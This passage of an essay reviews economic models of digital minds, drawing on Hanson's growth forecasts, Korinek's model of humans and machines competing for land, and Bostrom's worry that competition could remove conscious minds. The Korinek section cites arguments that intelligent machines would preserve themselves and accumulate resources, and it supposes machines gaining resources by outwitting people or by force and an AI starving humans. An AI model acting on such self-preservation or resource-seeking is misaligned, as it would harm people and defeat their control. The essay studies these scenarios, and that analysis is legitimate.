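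So very fast growth needs either hardware that keeps getting cheaper or an economy in which fixed inputs matter little. Hanson tested a case with both. He raised all three exponents by a fifth, which left less than 0.08 for fixed inputs, and slowed technological growth to keep present economic growth about the same. The economy then doubled in less than six months.

### When some jobs stay human

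Some customers may want a human to serve them, perhaps for the status it gives. If 5 percent of output is reserved for human labour in such jobs, growth with digital minds is 31 percent instead of 45, and the economy doubles in 27 months.

In this case, human wages rise almost as fast as output, by nearly 30 percent a year, but from a lower starting point. If human labour's share fell from 25 to 5 percent overnight, wages would drop by four fifths and take more than five years to recover. This wage growth depends on customers spending the same share of their income on human service however rich they become.

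The basic model also makes automation too sudden, since computers go from doing none of the human jobs to being able to do all of them. Hanson therefore worked out another version, in which he ranked jobs by how much better humans are at them. Computers do every job below some border and humans do the rest. In the job at the border an employer doesn't care which of the two she hires, so

human wage = human advantage in the border job × rent on a computer

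If a person does the work of five computers in the border job, she earns five times the rent on one. As computers get cheaper, the border moves to jobs where humans have a larger advantage. The falling rent lowers the wage, while the growing advantage raises it.

At first the human wage rises. It is proportional to output per person multiplied by the fraction of jobs that humans still do. That fraction shrinks by about a twentieth when computers' share of jobs rises from 5 to 10 percent, which economic growth can easily make up for, but it halves when their share rises from 90 to 95 percent.

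The middle of the transition could be quick. Hanson supposes that the human advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, computers' share of jobs rises from 25 to 75 percent in four years. If interest rates also hold steady, the rent on a computer falls to a quarter of its starting level while the human advantage at the border between human and computer jobs triples, so his equations imply that human wages fall by a quarter. The number of computers per person rises 27-fold.

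Whether wages later rise or fall depends on whether the human advantage has a limit. If people are never worth more than, say, a hundred computers in any job, the advantage stops growing and wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If some jobs remain in which the advantage is even larger, wages can keep rising. The equations don't determine which case is true, and later models of automation by task deal mostly with this question. Hanson also tried separating software from hardware and training from raw labour, and found much the same pattern.

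In his 2008 article, Hanson compared jobs to a landscape and cheaper machines to rising water that floods the jobs machines take over. Because emulations resemble humans at nearly every task, the landscape would be a wide plateau for them, and a small further drop in their cost would let them take over all the jobs on it. AI built from scratch is much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so its landscape has more slopes. This suggests a slower transition than the one Hanson expected from emulations.

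### When experience improves technology

Up to this point technology improves at a fixed rate, no matter how large the economy gets. Hanson also tried the opposite assumption, that all improvement comes from experience. He chose the strength of this effect to reproduce today's growth. Each doubling of all the output ever produced raises general technology by about 17 percent, and each doubling of accumulated experience with computers cuts their price by about 46 percent. The equation for growth becomes

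g = α · n / (1 − β − φ − γ / (1 − ψ))

where n is the growth rate of the human population, φ is 0.23 and measures how much general technology gains from experience, and ψ is 0.89 and does the same for computers. As digital minds take over work, part of α moves into γ, and the bottom of the fraction shrinks.

If digital minds take over work worth 0.9 percent of output, α falls from 0.25 to 0.241 and the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. If technology improved at a fixed rate, the same change would only cut the doubling time to 14 years. When α falls to 0.24, the fraction's denominator is no longer positive and there is no steady growth rate. Each doubling of output then improves technology enough to make the next doubling come sooner, so growth keeps speeding up.

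Hanson treated this as a demonstration and went back to fixed rates for his main estimate. That seems right, because it's hard to trust a forecast in which a tenth of a percentage point separates doubling every 13 months from endless acceleration. The calibration also assumes that all present technical progress comes from experience. The demonstration still suggests that the 45 percent figure could be too low, if larger markets and more researchers speed up invention at all.

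### What Hanson left out

Hanson assumes that manufacturers can produce capital instantly and that it never wears out. Neither assumption changes his long-run growth rate. If computers wear out at a fixed rate, their rent is higher, and if they take a fixed time to build, interest during the wait adds to their cost. But the rent still falls as fast as before, and the growth equation depends only on how fast it falls.

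Delays would matter more on the way to 45 percent. If a chip factory takes two years to build, the digital population would grow almost fivefold in that time at the model's pace, so investors would have to build for a market almost five times the present one. If they were more cautious, growth would stay below the model's figure for longer.

Such growth also requires a lot of saving. With the preferences mentioned earlier and an impatience of 2 percent a year, Hanson's equations imply that people would reinvest about three quarters of output, compared with a little over a third before digital minds. They would still consume more each year because output would grow so fast.

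Energy is a more serious omission. The rent on a computer covers interest and lost value but not electricity. If powering one mind costs the same each year while its computer gets cheaper, electricity eventually makes up most of the cost of running the mind. Wages then stop falling, and growth drops to the 4.3 percent in the last row of the table.

Trammell and Korinek describe a harder limit. Growth eventually stops if production requires an input in fixed supply and machines are a poor substitute for it. They doubt that natural resources will stop growth soon, since resources earn less than 5 percent of output and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if energy use rose with output at 45 percent a year, it would match the energy in all of that sunlight in 19 years.

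### Growth modes and the forecast for 2025

Hanson pointed to past jumps in growth to defend his model of an economy that doubles in 18 months, a rate so far from experience that many readers would reject the model for that reason alone. He later used the same jumps to support monthly doubling. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes world output over two million years as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time.

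Hanson took most of his data from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who estimated early output from the size of the population. The numbers are rough even for recent centuries. To allow for new kinds of goods, DeLong (1998) multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary.

Hanson fitted two curves to these data. One adds the modes together. The other, which he preferred, lets an old and a new mode assist or displace each other, so the change between them can be gradual or sharp. The last row of the table assumes another jump about as large as one of the earlier ones.

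| Growth mode | Doubling time if the modes simply add up | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode from 1730 | 58 years | (not needed) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if there is one | 18 days to 4 years | 9 to 16 days |

The two curves fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent. But their estimates for the current growth mode differ by a factor of more than two, and the next mode could be a hundred times slower under one curve than under the other.

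The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for about as many doublings as one of the earlier modes. This gave dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on the curve, the earlier mode and the way of counting. Three of these dates had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000. He also tested both curves by fitting them only to data from before 1900. Simple addition forecast a 35-fold increase in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version forecast a 22-fold increase, mainly because it placed the arrival of the industrial mode about 40 years later than when fitted to the full data. Hanson concluded that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates.

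Hanson's published forecasts changed accordingly. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he cited an early version of the history for a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, a web page summarising his early papers, he predicted that the change would come in the next 50 years or so and that the economy would then double every one month to four years. The same page describes another of his essays from 1998, in which he used historical trends to estimate that a switch to fast growth was about a century and a half away, unless a very broadly useful technology brought it forward. In the final version of the history paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a switch within a century to a growth mode with a doubling time measured in days. In 2008 he thought the transition was either already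 overdue or due by about 2075.

The year 2025 has passed, and the world economy still grows by only a few percent a year. This is evidence against the forecast but doesn't refute it, because a median leaves half of the probability for later dates. A more basic problem is that the preferred curve puts the industrial mode's takeover in 2020, which implies that the economy should have grown by a little over 5 percent a year during the previous two decades, doubling in about 13 years. According to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. DeLong's allowance for new goods adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, which closes less than half of the gap.

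Roodman fitted a different curve to the long-run record, in which growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger. The median year in which the curve reaches infinite output is 2047. He does not expect that to happen, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus, based on more recent data, that put growth of 20 percent a year at least a century away. The long record is good evidence that growth rates can change by a large factor, but it does little to help predict when.

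Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, reposted an essay that describes how a new mode of growth would show up in the statistics. Hanson supposed that the world economy grows by 6 percent in 2040. If the transition is as gradual as the one from farming to industry, growth would be 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046. Finney asked how this fit with Hanson's earlier view that the economy takes a long time to absorb even widely useful technologies such as the computer. The essay's best answer is that about 70 percent of world income pays for human labour, so a cheap substitute for labour would affect far more of the economy than cheaper energy or land. If Hanson is right about the pace, today's ordinary growth figures are little help in predicting the economy five years from now, and workers who wait for the statistics to change will have very little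 time to find another source of income.

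## Korinek's model of humans and machines living on the same resources

In Hanson's growth model, investors buy the computers, so the income from digital minds goes to people who own capital. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Anton Korinek considers machines that can keep what they earn. He models humans and machines as two populations that draw on the same land and energy, and works out how many of each those resources can support. The source is a set of slides for a January 2018 economics conference, which Korinek revised for later talks. The slides give definitions, an example and results, but no proofs.

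### Machines as a second population

Economists normally treat people as agents who work, consume and have preferences, and machines as objects that people invest in. In the Darden School of Business article *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek argues that this makes it harder to see how much machines already influence what people read, buy and vote for. His model describes humans and machines in the same way, as entities that absorb resources, supply work and multiply at a rate that depends on how much they absorb. He told the school that food and electricity serve the same economic function.

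For each population the rule is

L′ = G(x) · L

where L is its size now, L′ is its size in the next period, x is the amount of resources each member absorbs, and G is a growth factor that rises with x. Each population also has a need, s, which is the amount of x at which G equals one. If members absorb more than s the population grows, and if they absorb less it shrinks.

It is reasonable to assume that the number of machines rises with income, since more resources buy more computers. The assumption fits people less well because their numbers respond only weakly to income. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, allows for this with a version in which the human population grows at a fixed rate however high income rises, but can shrink if income falls below subsistence.

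The model assumes that machines spend resources on themselves. A machine whose earnings all go to its owner is ordinary capital. Korinek bases the assumption on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and by Bostrom. They argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would try to preserve itself, improve itself and accumulate resources.

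### What a given amount of land can support

Korinek defines the Malthusian frontier as the set of paired human and machine population sizes that the available resources can sustain indefinitely. He excludes pairs in which one population could be larger without making the other smaller. He renamed it the "absorption frontier" in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (September 2018).

His example has a single product, which both humans and machines live on:

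Y = T^α · (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is output and T is a fixed factor such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. Human and machine labour add up, as in Hanson's model, but here a machine with four times a person's productivity can replace four people. As in the wage equation for land and labour, α is the exponent on the fixed factor.

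The numbers from here on are illustrative and do not come from Korinek. Let α be 0.5 and T be 1, and let each human have a productivity and a need of 1. Humans alone then sustain a population of 1, which could stand for a billion people, because they produce 1 and need 1. A population of 2 would produce only 1.41 and need 2, so it would shrink.

The example then adds machines, each with a productivity of 4 and a need of 1. The first machine adds 2 to output and uses up 1, so whoever owns the land gains by running it. Each further machine adds less, and the owners stop when the next one would add only what it needs. If humans own all the land, the economy then sustains 4/3 humans and 2/3 machines, with an output of 2. The human wage falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a quarter of what a person needs, and land rent covers the other 0.75.

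Korinek shows that a human-owned economy uses machines only if (1 − α) · A_m / s_m is at least A_h / s_h, which here requires a machine productivity of at least 2. A less productive machine would not help humans, because it would take more from the shared supply than it adds.

If machines own the land instead, they keep the rent and use it to run more machines. The economy then sustains 4 machines and no humans. One person would add only 0.125 units of output but need 1 unit, so the machines would have no economic reason to support anyone. The table also shows cases where humans and machines each own some of the land.

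| Share of land that humans own | Humans | Machines | Total output | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.250 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.200 |
| 56% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 0.167 |
| 29% | 0.58 | 2.92 | 3.5 | 0.143 |
| 0% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 0.125 |

Technology is the same in every row, so differences in the human population come only from ownership. Humans must keep about 56 percent of the land just to sustain the population they had before machines. Output is highest in the row with no people, so strong economic growth would not show that humans were doing well.

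Korinek offers two readings of the first row. Humans may own the machines as well as the land, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke", working for a wage of 1 and spending all of it on their own upkeep. The numbers are the same either way, so in this model freeing the machines leaves humans no worse off. Humans start to lose when machines acquire land.

The frontier also measures population, not living standards. In the first row, 1.33 humans live at bare subsistence because the population has grown until it uses up the gain. If people kept the population at 1, the same land and a few more machines would give each person 1.25 times what they need.

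### An economy without human customers

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) give two reasons for calling it a fallacy that machines need people to buy what they make. This argument is a common reply to such models. The writer Martin Ford, for example, argues that people must earn wages so that they can buy goods and keep the economy going.

Demand need not come from humans. In the last row of the table, the machines make 4 units of output and use all 4 to keep themselves running, so nothing goes unsold. In a real economy of this kind, server farms would replace agricultural farms. People can also buy things without earning wages. In the first row, three quarters of what people consume comes from rent, and Korinek and Juelfs add profits, benefits and government spending as other possible sources.

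A machine economy does not need human demand, but the argument for this shows only that such an economy could work once it exists. Companies that sell food and furniture might lose their customers years before companies that sell to machines had grown enough to replace them. The argument also requires machines that buy things for themselves, because machines that only filled orders from people would stand idle if the orders stopped.

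Korinek thinks the shift may already have begun. His 2019 slides divide American spending in 2018 by who absorbs it, counting consumption (68 percent of GDP) as human and investment (18 percent) as machine. He also points to rising programmer pay and land prices in Silicon Valley. This evidence is weak. Investment in a shoe factory counts as machine absorption even though people wear the shoes, and in the first row of the table machines absorb a third of output while humans own everything. One can't tell from spending on machines whom an economy serves without also knowing who owns the machines and the land.

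### When humans would survive

Korinek's main result concerns what happens as machines keep getting more productive. Human wages and the human population both fall towards zero, he states, unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so humans keep all the fixed factors.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into the goods humans consume.
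- Human labour is essential for making something that machines cannot do without.

He calls this the "Law of Iron Population", a pun on the iron law by which Malthus's followers expected wages to return to subsistence.

#### Different resources

Humans and machines will probably need some of the same resources. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) lists land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits and rare-earth deposits among the fixed factors that may matter in an AI economy. People could feed themselves without satellite orbits, but they need land to grow food, and machines can use the same land for solar panels and data centres. Sharing land alone would be enough to break the condition that humans and machines use separate resources.

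Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reports that the economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people may keep well-paid jobs after AI surpasses them at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. But Smith concedes that if energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable to starve humans in order to make more AI. Sharing a resource with machines does humans little harm while the machines use only a small part of it, so people might see no warning in food prices until the machine population was already very large.

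#### Essential human work

Machines today depend on people to mine materials, build chip factories and repair data centres. Farming once depended as much on horses, which Korinek uses as his example of a population displaced by a substitute.

Korinek and Juelfs calculate that if a machine that can replace a worker costs a billion dollars and its cost halves every two years, it would take about 40 years to become cheaper than a person who can subsist on a thousand dollars. Mohseni writes that the dependence would end if AI could do all human work, a case Korinek later modelled with the economist Donghyun Suh, or if robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. Mohseni allows that the dependence could last if new tasks for humans keep appearing.

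Even essential work may not pay enough to live on. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one person to switch on the machines each morning. Nothing would run without that person, but if many people can press the switch and they have little other work, competition pushes the wage below subsistence. In a Malthusian model, the number of people would then shrink until the remaining few earned enough to live on. The need for human labor therefore prevents extinction, but the surviving population could consist only of maintenance workers.

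For the same reason, Korinek and Juelfs reject the claim that comparative advantage will protect human wages. Trade theory explains why a country that is worse at making everything still gains from trade, but it takes the country's workers as given, whether or not their earnings cover the cost of keeping them alive. In the last row of the table, a person could earn 0.125 by doing useful work for the machines but would need eight times that to survive.

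Mohseni's bargaining model gives an idea of how much an AI would have to depend on humans for them to keep their standard of living. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. Humans then need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Assuming that a quarter is enough to keep human labour and infrastructure going, an AI indifferent to human welfare gains by leaving them that share only if it would otherwise lose more than a quarter of its output. Humans could therefore contribute a fifth of the AI's output and still have too little bargaining power to secure the share they need.

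Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study one kind of essential work, which is restoring AI systems after a failure that hits many of them at once. If AI cannot restore itself, a shrinking human population leaves it more exposed to such failures. In their model, this prevents AI from driving humans to extinction. The protection can disappear once AI can repair itself and grow without help. While AI still depends on people, AI systems benefit from helping them only if people restore the helpful systems first. If people restore all systems alike, those that did not help recover just as well and have used fewer resources.

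#### Keeping the land

Land ownership could protect people for much longer, and Korinek's condition seems stricter than his own example requires. If humans own only a tenth of the land, it supports a human population of 0.22 at a machine productivity of 4. If machine productivity rises to 40, the same tenth supports 1.93, almost twice the human population before machines. Wages are close to zero, but the rent on land has risen tenfold. Without any trade with the machines, people could still farm their own tenth and sustain a population of 0.1. In this example, the human population falls towards zero only if the human share of the land shrinks faster than machine productivity grows.

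Korinek suggests that the share might shrink because machines may be more productive and more patient than people, so they could save more and buy up land over time. A family that sold its land would get a high price and might live well for a generation, but its grandchildren would have neither rental income nor a living wage. Machines might also gain resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. Korinek's example is the computer virus, which uses computing power without the owner's permission.

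A law against machine ownership would close only some of these routes. Corporations already own property, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations that AI agents would control. Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, distinguishes property rights from actual control over how resources are used. He sees an early example in technology companies, which accumulate wealth that their shareholders have little control over.

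Humans must also be able to enforce their property rights. Mohseni models an AI that needs nothing from people and does not care about them. If humans again need a quarter of all resources, they keep it only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what the AI can produce. As the AI grows, the same amount of damage destroys a smaller fraction of that capacity. Mohseni concludes that humans would eventually depend on the AI being aligned with them, or valuing their welfare. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites for the opposite view, argues that an AI with no need for humans also has less reason to harm them. Even if he is right, the machines in Korinek's model could price humans out of land without any hostility.

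In his September 2018 slides, Korinek suggests three policies: a guaranteed subsistence income, a "human reservation" in which people hold restricted property rights, and efforts to steer technology. A reservation could forbid people to sell the land they live on. His synopsis adds that governments can tax fixed factors such as land without discouraging production, because a tax does not reduce the amount of land. In the example above, a tax that took all the land rent and paid it to humans would reproduce the first row of the table even if machines owned all the land.

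Korinek and Lockwood take this further, with an AI that owns all the capital in the economy and spends part of its output on its own goals. Their main calculation has no fixed factor, so capital can keep growing. People live entirely on a tax on that capital, and the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. If the AI's capital would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax, both it and human consumption grow by about 15 percent with the tax. With preferences that Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the best rate in the same case is about 11 percent and growth is slower.

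A tax has an advantage over private landholding because no family can sell its share and leave its grandchildren with nothing. But the calculation assumes that a government can collect the tax from an AI that owns everything else.

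## Bostrom's case that competition could remove what makes life valuable

In the last row of Korinek's table, the land supports four machines and no people. For Bostrom, how bad that would be depends on what the machines are like. He writes in *The Future of Human Evolution* that whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon seems to make no fundamental moral difference. He fears that competition could favour machines that feel nothing, or minds that do nothing but work.

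Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing good outcomes because it has done so until now. He objects that anyone who can look back on such a history must live on a planet where it went well. If life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, observers on the remaining planets would still see a long record of success. And even if progress was likely in the past, the conditions that produced it may not last. He argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling out a bad outcome, though he doesn't predict one.

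### Why high incomes may be temporary

Few people care about the number of their descendants for its own sake. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly any men do. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because people's desires have not adapted to a world with birth control and plentiful food. Average income can stay high while this disequilibrium lasts.

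If technology and society stopped changing, Bostrom would expect later generations to want more children or to dislike birth control. Culture could cause this shift faster than genes. Hutterite women, whose sect opposes birth control, had nine children on average, according to data from 1953 that he cites. With digital minds, the adjustment could be almost immediate.

Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses wages and population in such a world. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 17*, the chapter reaches the same result as Hanson's growth model: wages fall to about the price of a machine, and the income goes to owners of capital. Bostrom adds that population growth depends partly on how new minds get their initial resources. If they draw on a common pool, the lineages that copy themselves most will take the most from it, and the population will grow until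 the pool is exhausted. If parents must provide for their own copies, they have a reason to stop earlier.

That rule would protect a welfare budget but do little to keep wages up, because copies like those of Hanson's contract lawyer can start on borrowed money.

Bostrom suggests that most humans might become "idle rentiers" who live on meagre savings or state benefits, surrounded by medicine and entertainment they can't afford. *Superintelligence 18*, the guide to the next part of the chapter, argues that this isn't especially likely, because people with some capital should do well unless they lose it or have very large families.

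### Minds that buy in their parts

Bostrom's first scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", starts with emulations much like Hanson's. Researchers then learn to isolate the part of a mind that does one task and connect it to parts of other minds. An emulation that needs to do its accounts finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module from a specialist firm than to keep its own. Next it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it pays an "executive module" to scan its goals and run its life.

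Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread. Some emulations may prefer to keep doing their own arithmetic for enjoyment, but this makes them less productive, and over time emulations that have stopped doing so outcompete them.

Competition may eventually leave nobody who feels anything. Bostrom points out that few people think a corporation has feelings beyond those of its employees, or that erasing a piece of code hurts it. A system assembled from rented modules might be cleverer than any human and still be no more conscious than a corporation. A society of such systems, which he calls "a Disneyland with no children" in *Superintelligence*, could be immensely productive with no one to enjoy the results.

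Bostrom acknowledges that outsourcing might stop early. A language module may work well only with the mathematics module it developed alongside, in which case the most efficient unit could be roughly a whole human mind. Economists since Ronald Coase have studied a similar question about firms, which do some work themselves because dealing with outside suppliers is costly.

The step from outsourcing to the loss of consciousness is harder to assess because nobody knows which kinds of processing produce experience. The human brain also has specialised parts, so a network of rented modules might be conscious too. But Bostrom's argument requires only that it might not be, because a buyer who compares modules by price and performance has no reason to check whether the network is conscious.

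In Bostrom's second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on repetitive tasks, such as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, friendship, art and games have disappeared. People enjoy these things because an inclination towards them helped their ancestors, but it may not help a worker in a digital economy.

### Whether display, play and joy would pay

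One reason for hope is that animals and people have always put effort into things with no obvious use. Biologists explain many of these as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, so peahens benefit from preferring one. A sense of humour or musical talent may likewise have been signs of a good brain.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that costly displays would preserve what people value. Many displays exist to attract mates, and minds that copy themselves don't need mates. Auditors might inspect a digital mind directly and certify its abilities, much as a lender asks for bank statements instead of looking at the applicant's watch. Some displays are also worthless in themselves. For example, at the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, chiefs competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

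A reader of *Superintelligence 17* asked why, if auditing works so well, men do not already court women with an app through which an accounting firm vouches for their wealth and fitness. One reply was that the first man to try it would look strange, which is itself a bad signal. Another was that saying "I have lots of money" shows poor social skills. These replies suggest that auditing replaces display slowly where people judge taste or manners. An employer who can test a thousand copies of a worker before hiring one has less need of such signals.

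Hanson thinks play is useful. His post *Play Will Persist* started a long argument on Overcoming Bias, where one commenter, evidently Hanson, mocked the idea that play is "just an accident that has lasted for 100 million years". Others answered that play mainly helps young animals learn, and that adults play less. A tiger rests for much of the day because it would gain little from more hunting, whereas an emulation can sell every extra hour. Hanson's side replied that humans keep many youthful traits as adults because those traits remain useful.

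Even if play helps learning, copying might make play rare. A clan can let one worker play while it trains, then make a million copies of the trained worker. Only jobs in which each worker must keep learning would need workers who continue to play.

Bostrom discusses digital workers' feelings in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. He thinks it is a mistake to ask how a person would feel in an emulation's place, because the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery could easily adjust its mood. In a competitive economy, a worker's owner would choose the mood that earns the most, so workers' happiness would depend on whether happy workers produce more.

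Human happiness is some evidence that minds can be both happy and productive. People rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and evolution might not have made them so cheerful if cheerfulness had hurt their chances of surviving and reproducing. But Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved to show others that one was healthy and well liked. If so, people may be happier than their work requires, and an employer might do better with workers who are anxious about making mistakes.

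In Bostrom's worst case, life is like running on a steep treadmill, in pain, with no break until death in 49 years. In the best case, the most productive mood is "joyful eagerness" and the economy is close to paradise. He also thinks that later machines might feel neither pleasure nor pain, because some other system of motivation works better. He doesn't say which case is most likely, and he had little evidence to judge by. Because the possible outcomes vary so widely, he sees great value in keeping some power able to intervene, and in giving workers a way to end their lives if life becomes unbearable.

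### Alexander's sharper version

Scott Alexander is less cautious in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thinks that fierce competition, combined with the power to edit minds, must remove everything that does not directly raise output, including love, family, art and hobbies. An agent might occasionally give up some income on principle, but such agents would die out. Agents would then have free choice only in name, because any choice except the most profitable one would be fatal.

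In the most vivid version, the agents are tiny and very fast, and act almost entirely on reflex. An outside observer would mistake their economy for a region of space with odd physical laws, much as bacteria on a plate of agar look at first like white spots.

His one hope is that new life might arise on top of this economy. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, some patterns can copy themselves. Patterns of trade might also copy themselves and evolve until they were intelligent. No trader would have to give up profit for this to happen, just as no atom has to break a physical law for an animal to exist. Alexander warns readers that the essay descends into "total crackpottery", and he thinks a singleton is more likely than this kind of competition.

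His first claim deserves more attention than the hope, but "must" is too strong. A habit disappears only if someone can remove it without damaging the worker and can tell that the change helped. Hanson's emulations are copies of human brains that nobody understands well enough to redesign, and only a limited number of adjustments to them are useful. Curiosity and affection may be hard to separate from competence in such minds. Alexander assumes that minds can be edited at will, which would probably become possible only later. Hanson expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two by the calendar, so he could be right about that period and Alexander about what follows.

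### Dying out and losing share

Bostrom calls agents with rich lives eudaemonic, after the Greek word for flourishing. He writes that they might be "outcompeted", in either of two senses. They might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth keeps shrinking.

Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 99 percent of all wealth, and their rivals, who spend nothing on enjoyment, double their wealth every period. The eudaemonic agents spend part of each period's returns on living well and reinvest the rest. The table shows how long their share of wealth takes to fall.

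| Returns spent on living well | Growth in wealth per period | Periods until their share is 50% | Periods until their share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 16 | 32 |
| 10% | 90% | 90 | 179 |
| 1% | 99% | 917 | 1,833 |

In the first row, the eudaemonic agents are more than 600 times richer than at the start when their share has fallen to one half, and they are still getting richer when it reaches 1 percent, so they decline only relative to their rivals. In the last row, growth would run into physical limits long before their share changed much. Rivals might still gradually buy up land and energy after growth stopped, but if living well cost little, the eudaemonic agents would have a great deal of time.

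Bostrom considers even a shrinking share for eudaemonic agents a disaster, because their rivals use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. But he accepts that unfeeling robots that own property could benefit eudaemonic agents if the robots increased the total resources available. A falling share is therefore a loss only if the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had more in absolute terms. Such a loss seems plausible for unclaimed resources in space, which efficient rivals might reach first, but less so for factories that would not exist without the rivals.

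### Why screening would fail

The simplest remedy would be to prevent ruthless agents from arising. A computer can catch copying errors by checking that a copy matches its original before running it. Changes after copying are harder to guard against, because minds learn, adopt new ideas, add abilities and combine modules in untried ways. Bostrom suggests that a mind about to alter itself could appoint a trusted copy with the power to reverse the change. This might catch some mistakes, but to catch all of them a society would have to ban experiments and stop developing, which he thinks undesirable in itself.

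Screening would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. As with the willing lawyer, a few such people are enough, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them from the population. He would still ban some especially dangerous designs, such as powerful AI with goals hostile to human values, but only as a supplement to other policies.

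### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton can steer selection

The remaining option is to change which minds selection favours. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their human interests. Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban because under a tax firms would still outsource the tasks where doing so saves the most. He also argues that private spending by those who value rich lives may not be enough to sustain them. Efficient agents might steal property or manipulate the law in their favour. The values of the eudaemonic population might drift over generations. And many people might want such lives to exist in the distant future but leave others to pay for them.

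A country that adopted this policy alone could shape the population within its borders, but it would grow more slowly than a country that sought only to maximize output. Selection would act on countries instead of individuals. The first country would lose influence or abandon its policy, and might abandon it early if its leaders foresaw the result. A singleton has no rivals, so it could accept slower growth indefinitely. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution over the long run.

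Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents might survive a war without a singleton. The two sides would probably not divide into kind and ruthless agents. If minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning one and be safe from then on. But an alliance that could guarantee their safety would be a singleton, and war would have been a wasteful way to create it.

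This reply shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how a singleton is defined. Bostrom counts a stable alliance or a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton, so almost any arrangement that reliably limited competition everywhere would qualify. This broad definition makes his claim more plausible, but it also means the claim gives less support to a world government in particular. The outcome also depends on how much growth the kinder policy gives up. A country that gives up half its growth will soon fall behind, but the table suggests that one giving up a hundredth could keep most of its position for as long as growth lasts, provided that its rivals can't conquer it.

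Bostrom does not conclude that people should start building a singleton now. A singleton could reduce the risk from competition while raising the risk of an oppressive regime that is global and permanent.

### Whether low-paid copies would have bad lives

Hanson does not think subsistence wages would make the workers' lives bad. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he noted that near-subsistence wages were typical for most of human history and that most animals have lived in much the same way. Anyone who thinks such a life is worse than never existing would have to think the same about the lives of a great many of our ancestors.

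Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses surveys to show that people who live in poverty do not share the romantic view that it is harmless. This is good evidence that more income would improve their lives, but people can be dissatisfied and still glad to be alive. The evidence also applies poorly to emulations, who need not be hungry or ill. Bayesian Investor's review of *The Age of Em* describes most of the book's emulations as comfortable enough that it would seem wrong to appeal for charity on the grounds that they are poor.

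In the discussion below *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson argued that earning a low wage is "just not like being a slave", and pointed again to the pleasant surroundings that emulations could have. One reader replied that comfort adds only so much to a life. Another thought that emulations who cared about their surroundings would lose their jobs to others who didn't. Hanson answered that a room can be luxurious without being distracting. He is probably right about minds that remain human, but his answer does not help if employers can profit from removing the capacity to enjoy the room.

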